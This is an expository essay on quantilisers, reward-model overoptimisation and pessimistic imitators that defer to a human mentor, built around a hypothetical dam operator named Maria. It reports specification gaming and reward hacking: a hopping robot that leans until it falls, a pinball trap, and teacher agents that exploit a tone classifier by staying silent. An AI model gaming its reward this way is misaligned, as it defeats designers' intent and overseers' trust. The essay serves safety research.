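In 2015, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, a compromise between sampling and searching. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announcement of her work, describes the problem it was meant to solve. A maximiser told to make money on the stock market would not take into account whether it caused a crash.

A quantiliser starts from a distribution of human actions, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, such as the top 1%. If *q* is 100%, it imitates people. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes more like a maximiser restricted to actions that people sometimes take.

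Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's main results. The basic one is a limit on how much more often than people a quantiliser can take any given action:

Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*) / *q*

D(*a*) is the probability of action *a* in the human distribution, and Q(*a*) is the probability that the quantiliser takes it. The limit holds because, at worst, the action is in the top fraction, and discarding everything else multiplies its probability by 1/*q*. Suppose one in a million ordinary human actions is catastrophic:

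| Fraction *q* | Highest possible chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.0001% | No limit |

These figures are for a single decision. Over 10,000 independent decisions, a person with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each time has about a 1% chance of causing at least one, and a quantiliser with *q* at 1% could have up to a 63% chance.

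Taylor also proved that in one setting no method offers a better guarantee than a quantiliser. In that setting, the score may leave out harms of any size but no benefits, and the designers know only that the omitted harm is small on average across the actions people take. If a system makes some action far more likely than a quantiliser would, that action could be the one with the hidden harm, for all the designers know. The common method of maximising a weighted sum of the score and the action's resemblance to human behaviour also has this problem. It can still choose the same action every time, and there is no limit to how much hidden harm that action could do.

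*When to use quantilization* explains that if hidden benefits can be unlimited too, a quantiliser has no guarantee and only pure imitation does. Suppose Maria walks along the top of the dam every evening and often spots leaks that would have been disastrous, but the score gives her no credit for this. A quantiliser might drop the walks because they score badly and keep some other habit of hers that does hidden damage. Her behaviour was safe on average only because she did both. The post concludes that quantilising makes sense for a task only if doing somewhat better than a person is good enough and the designers have put everything important into either the score or the examples. It leaves open whether any important real task meets both conditions.

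Carey tested quantilisers on three simple games, each with a score that differed from what the designers wanted. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the system trained to maximise it leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could score indefinitely. The quantilisers did better than the maximisers in all three games by the designers' real standard. But only one quantiliser, with *q* at 1% in the hopping game, clearly did better than plain imitation, and in the other two games quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory gave a guarantee only for the pinball game, so it was not a good guide to where quantilising would help.

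The most important assumption is that the quantiliser has the right distribution of human actions. Carey's systems had to estimate theirs from recorded games, and an act-based agent would have to get its distribution from the predictor. If the predictor assigns a 1% chance to something that people do once in a million times, then with *q* at 1% the limit becomes 0.01 / 0.01, or 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

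Errors in the other direction make the system useless. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, though not in the way people do. If it learns to imitate a person filling in the grid, the imitation will usually fail. If the imitation succeeds once in a million attempts, a quantiliser built on it with *q* at 1% would succeed at most once in 10,000, even though the AI could solve the puzzle its own way.

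### What optimising against a learned score does

Developers of language models already optimise for predicted approval. They commonly train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the language model to earn high predicted ratings. In *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied how this goes wrong. They treated one reward as the "real" one, set up a simpler proxy that closely agreed with it on the original model's outputs, and optimised for the proxy. According to Cohen and colleagues, real reward was roughly a quadratic function of the amount of optimisation, rising to a peak and then declining.

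Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured optimisation by the KL divergence from the original model. This is the average evidence that the new model's behaviour gives an observer that it isn't the original. Each nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Developers limit or penalise this divergence to keep a language model close to the original. A quantiliser that picks from the top 1% is at most 4.6 nats from the human distribution.

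An experiment by Cohen and colleagues shows how little protection such a limit may give. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The agent earned reward when another model classified the student's replies as positive in tone. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the base policy. The limit was either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

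The agents learned to stay silent. If the teacher was silent, the student tended to be silent too, and an empty reply earned a neutral 0.5. Once the conversation had gone quiet, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used little of an agent's budget and most of it could go towards the initial switch to silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the original model's teaching over the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time.

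A budget of 10 nats allows an agent to do consistently what the base policy would do about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in even one real conversation in 22,000 would meet remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. If so, Mixtral gave silence more probability than people do, and the agents exploited the difference. (The researchers ran only seven agents and discarded one that had learned too little.)

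Ordinary training does little to prevent such errors. It penalises a predictor heavily for giving a low probability to something people do, but hardly at all for giving a low probability to something they never do. If a predictor gives 0.1% to an act Maria would never commit, its loss per prediction rises by only about 0.001 nats. An optimising system can then seek out that act and make it likely.

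### When the error is inside the prediction

Any learned score has errors that a search can exploit, whether or not the predictor treats people as maximisers. Yudkowsky's objection is about a more specific error, where the search happens inside the predictor's model of Maria. A system that samples from this model's prediction will still reproduce the result of that search, even if it does no searching itself.

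To compare the two problems, suppose the predictor divides its weight between a maximiser model and a rival that expects Maria to refuse. These are the ratings, from 0 to 1, that each model predicts she would give after thinking it over:

| Action | Maximiser model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Open the gates | 0.9 | 0 |
| Keep them shut | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Each model also predicts that Maria would take the action she rates higher. A system could sample her predicted action, or it could take the action with the higher average rating:

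| Weight on the maximiser model | Sampling Maria's action | Taking the higher average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | Opens the gates with a 97% chance | Opens the gates (0.87 against 0.22) |
| 3% | Opens the gates with a 3% chance | Keeps them shut (0.78 against 0.03) |

In the first row, both systems are disastrous, so Carey's distinction doesn't help. In the second row, searching is safer because the rival's opinion dominates the average. The second row also roughly matches the predictor in the earlier example after the argument from speech is taken into account. Although that predictor is mostly right about Maria, a system that sampled from it would drown the valley in about one in 33 such cases.

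### Knowing when to ask

Christiano's last reply to the objection was that the predictor only has to detect when its prediction is uncertain. The sign could be a conflict between hypotheses it is considering or between regularities it has learned. At the dam, "Maria does whatever has the highest expected value" conflicts with "people don't kill a thousand strangers because of a message". A system that detects this conflict can wake her.

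When the maximiser model has 97% of the weight, the predictor is badly wrong, but it still gives the rival model 3%. That is too little to change the result of averaging. Under a more cautious rule, the AI would take the models in order of probability until their combined weight passed a threshold, and act only if they agreed. With a threshold of 95%, it would use only the maximiser model and open the gates. With a threshold of 99%, it would also have to use the rival, and it would ask because the two models disagree.

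So Christiano's reply holds only if the predictor still gives some weight to a model that gets the case right, and the system has a rule that lets a small weight stop it.

Cohen and colleagues argue that without such a rule, an imitator's uncertainty is itself dangerous. In a new situation, an open-minded imitator must give some probability to many acts the person would never commit, because it doesn't know enough to rule them out. An agent that seeks reward while staying close to the imitator can make those acts likely. In the case where the maximiser model has only 3% of the weight, raising the chance of opening the gates from 3% to certainty would move the agent about 3.5 nats from the imitator, well within the smaller limit in the Mixtral experiment.

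They prove a general version for an ideal imitator based on Solomonoff induction, which favours shorter programs. Any description of Maria that fits her record can be changed into one in which she behaves the same way until some event happens for the first time, and from then on does whatever earns the agent the most reward. Suppose the event is a message from someone who claims to run the universe, and the extra clause adds 20 bits to the program. The altered description then starts with about a millionth of the original's weight (one part in 2²⁰). It keeps that relative weight until the first such message arrives, because the two descriptions make the same predictions until then. When the message comes, the agent can switch to seeking reward while diverging from the imitator by a total of about 14 nats.

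More data hardly helps. As Maria's record grows, the shortest description of an event that has never happened gets longer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its length grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

The theorem is about an imitator that nobody could build and an agent with a reward to pursue, which an act-based agent need not have. The Mixtral experiment supports the argument's claim that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behaviour unlike a person's. As Cohen and colleagues say, it doesn't show that the behaviour earning the most reward is usually simple.

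### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020) formalise the cautious rule in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent has many models of how the world works and what reward its actions will bring. It selects the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then judges each plan by the worst result that any of the selected models predicts, and chooses the plan whose worst result is best.

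We can apply this to the earlier table by treating Maria's rating as the reward. With β at 95%, the agent consults only the maximiser model and opens the gates. With β at 99%, the worst rating is 0 for opening them and 0.2 for keeping them shut, so the agent keeps them shut.

The agent can also let a mentor choose the action. It does this when even the best plan has a worst case of zero. It may also do this when its models predict that the mentor could earn much more than the agent's cautious plan would. The margin required is partly random.

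Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while the probability that it defers to her approaches zero. Their main safety result covers any event that has never happened before, as long as a program could detect the event within the computing limits that the designers set. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least:

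1 − (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*)

Here *w* is the agent's initial weight on the true model of the world. The proof uses an altered copy of the true model, in which reward stops for ever once the event happens, and *c* is the weight of that copy as a fraction of *w*. No observation can count against the copy until the event happens. If β is high enough, the agent therefore keeps considering the copy, finds that the worst-case reward is zero for any plan that causes the event, and chooses another plan or calls the mentor. An ordinary imitator is exploitable because of the same kind of model, one that fits all the data and whose predictions change only after something new happens. Such a model leads a pessimistic agent to avoid the new event, whereas it led the reward-seeking agent to go ahead.

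The designers don't have to list the events they fear, or even know how to describe them. This would help at the dam, where probably nobody has written a rule about men who run the universe.

But the guarantee requires far more pessimism than the 99% rule. Suppose *w* is 1% and *c* is one in a thousand. With β at 99%, the formula gives an upper limit of 1,000 on the chance of failure, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. To bring the limit down to 1%, β has to be 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make many decisions before the agent starts work, which would usually raise the true model's weight and so *w*.

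The result also assumes that the true model of the world is among the agent's candidates, and it covers only catastrophes that the mentor wouldn't cause. Nobody could run the agent except with very simple sets of models, because the calculation would otherwise be too large.

### An imitator that asks

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies similar pessimism to imitation, which is closer to what an act-based agent does. The system it describes has no reward to maximise. It keeps a set of models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any model under consideration assigns to that action. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks the person to choose.

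At the dam, the calculation might look like this:

| | Opens the gates | Keeps them shut | Asks Maria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser model (97%) | 99% | 1% | – |
| Rival model (3%) | 0% | 100% | – |
| Imitator | 0% | 1% | 99% |

The rule for which models count differs slightly from Cohen and Hutter's. A model counts if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all more probable models. The rival has 3% of the weight, so it counts if α is 0.03 or less. If α were 0.05, the imitator would use only the maximiser model and open the gates 99% of the time.

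Because of the minimum, the imitator's chance of taking any action can't be higher than Maria's as long as the true model of her is under consideration. If she would never open the gates, it never opens them without asking. With probability at least 1 − α/*w*, the true model stays under consideration for as long as the system runs. Here *w* is now the weight that the true model had at the start. If α is a thousandth of *w*, this probability is at least 99.9%.

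Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that the imitator asks less and less often. They ran a simulation in which an employee of a travel agency chose restaurants for three fussy clients, who would quit if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of her. Over 32,768 time steps, about three-eighths of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or in roughly 4% of the recommendations. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. The theorem's limit is too loose to show much about how often such a system would ask in practice, though. If all the models started with equal weight, it would limit the sum of the cubes of the imitator's asking probabilities only to about 10⁵⁰.

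In their later paper, Cohen and colleagues propose using this imitator as the base policy for an agent that seeks reward. Because the imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to do something, an agent that stays within a given number of nats of the imitator is also within that many nats of the person. They describe an ordinary limit as "Don't do anything I wouldn't do", and theirs as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The same property would fix Taylor's bound, which fails when the learned distribution gives a catastrophe more probability than people do.

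So far this is only theory. Cohen and colleagues say that approximating the pessimistic imitator with a practical amount of computation is an open problem, and that nobody has trained a leading language model this way.

### Rivals that make the same mistake

A cautious rule can help only if some model under consideration gets the new case right. The dam case gives some reason for optimism, because only one of the four versions of the maximiser model that fitted Maria's record opened the gates. A learner that gave each version a quarter of the weight would have to consult all four to reach 95% of the weight, and would find that three of them kept the gates shut. The same gaps in her record that leave the fatal version under consideration also leave the other three, which is a good argument for Christiano's view.

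This requires the learner to keep all the versions, though, and training a neural network normally produces only one network, which leaves nothing to compare it to. Developers often train several networks instead, called an ensemble, and look for disagreement among them. If each of five networks has a 10% chance of wrongly predicting that Maria would open the gates, and their errors are independent, all five will be wrong together in only one case in 100,000. But they could all be wrong together in one case in ten if their errors come from the same gap in the data.

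The networks could also share an assumption about how people choose. With the original numbers for the simulator's threat, expected utility and the version of prospect theory fitted to the Zurich students both favour opening the gates, so an ensemble of those two would agree on the massacre. Cohen and colleagues think ensembles may be a step in the right direction, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse them without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

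The theorems avoid this difficulty by assuming that the set already contains the true model of the person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit that this is often unrealistic, because any computational model of a person will differ from her somewhere. They think it plausible, but have not proved, that a good approximation would be enough, so that if the best available model of Maria rarely predicts a terrible action, the imitator will rarely take one. But if Maria refuses to value the valley and the stranger's victims on a single scale, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest people may, then a set of models that all use such a scale doesn't contain even a good approximation of her.

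### The cost of asking

A rule strict enough to catch every dangerous case will also stop the system in many harmless ones. With a threshold of 99.99999%, almost any unusual message would lead at least one model to predict something other than the obvious response. In an extreme case, the models' predictions might never match, and the imitator would hand every decision to Maria. The proofs show that questions become rarer, but don't rule out their continuing for ever, and Cohen and colleagues accept that the lasting need for human oversight may be a serious drawback.

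Engineers have tried less demanding methods. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe several experiments in which a system asked for help when it predicted that it would make an error or when the members of an ensemble disagreed. These systems needed relatively few questions to learn and made few serious mistakes. One group also found a way to ask questions in batches, which is more convenient for the person but takes more questions in total. But all of these experiments took place in settings that restart after a failure. A driving program can find out which of its confident predictions are wrong by crashing simulated cars, but at the dam the first such error would kill 1,000 people.

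Asking also takes time, and doing nothing while Maria wakes up is sometimes dangerous. If the program wakes her every night about crank messages, she may start replying "fine, take it", as she does to messages between meetings. The theorems assume that the mentor's answers are as good as her ordinary decisions, however many questions she gets.

The form of the question also matters. In both formal schemes, the mentor chooses the action herself instead of reviewing a plan made by the system. Cohen and Hutter note that someone may fail to recognise a dangerous plan even if she would never have come up with it. If a program asked Maria to approve a long schedule of gate movements, she could therefore consent to a flood without realising it. She probably wouldn't choose one if the program showed her the message and asked what she wanted to do.
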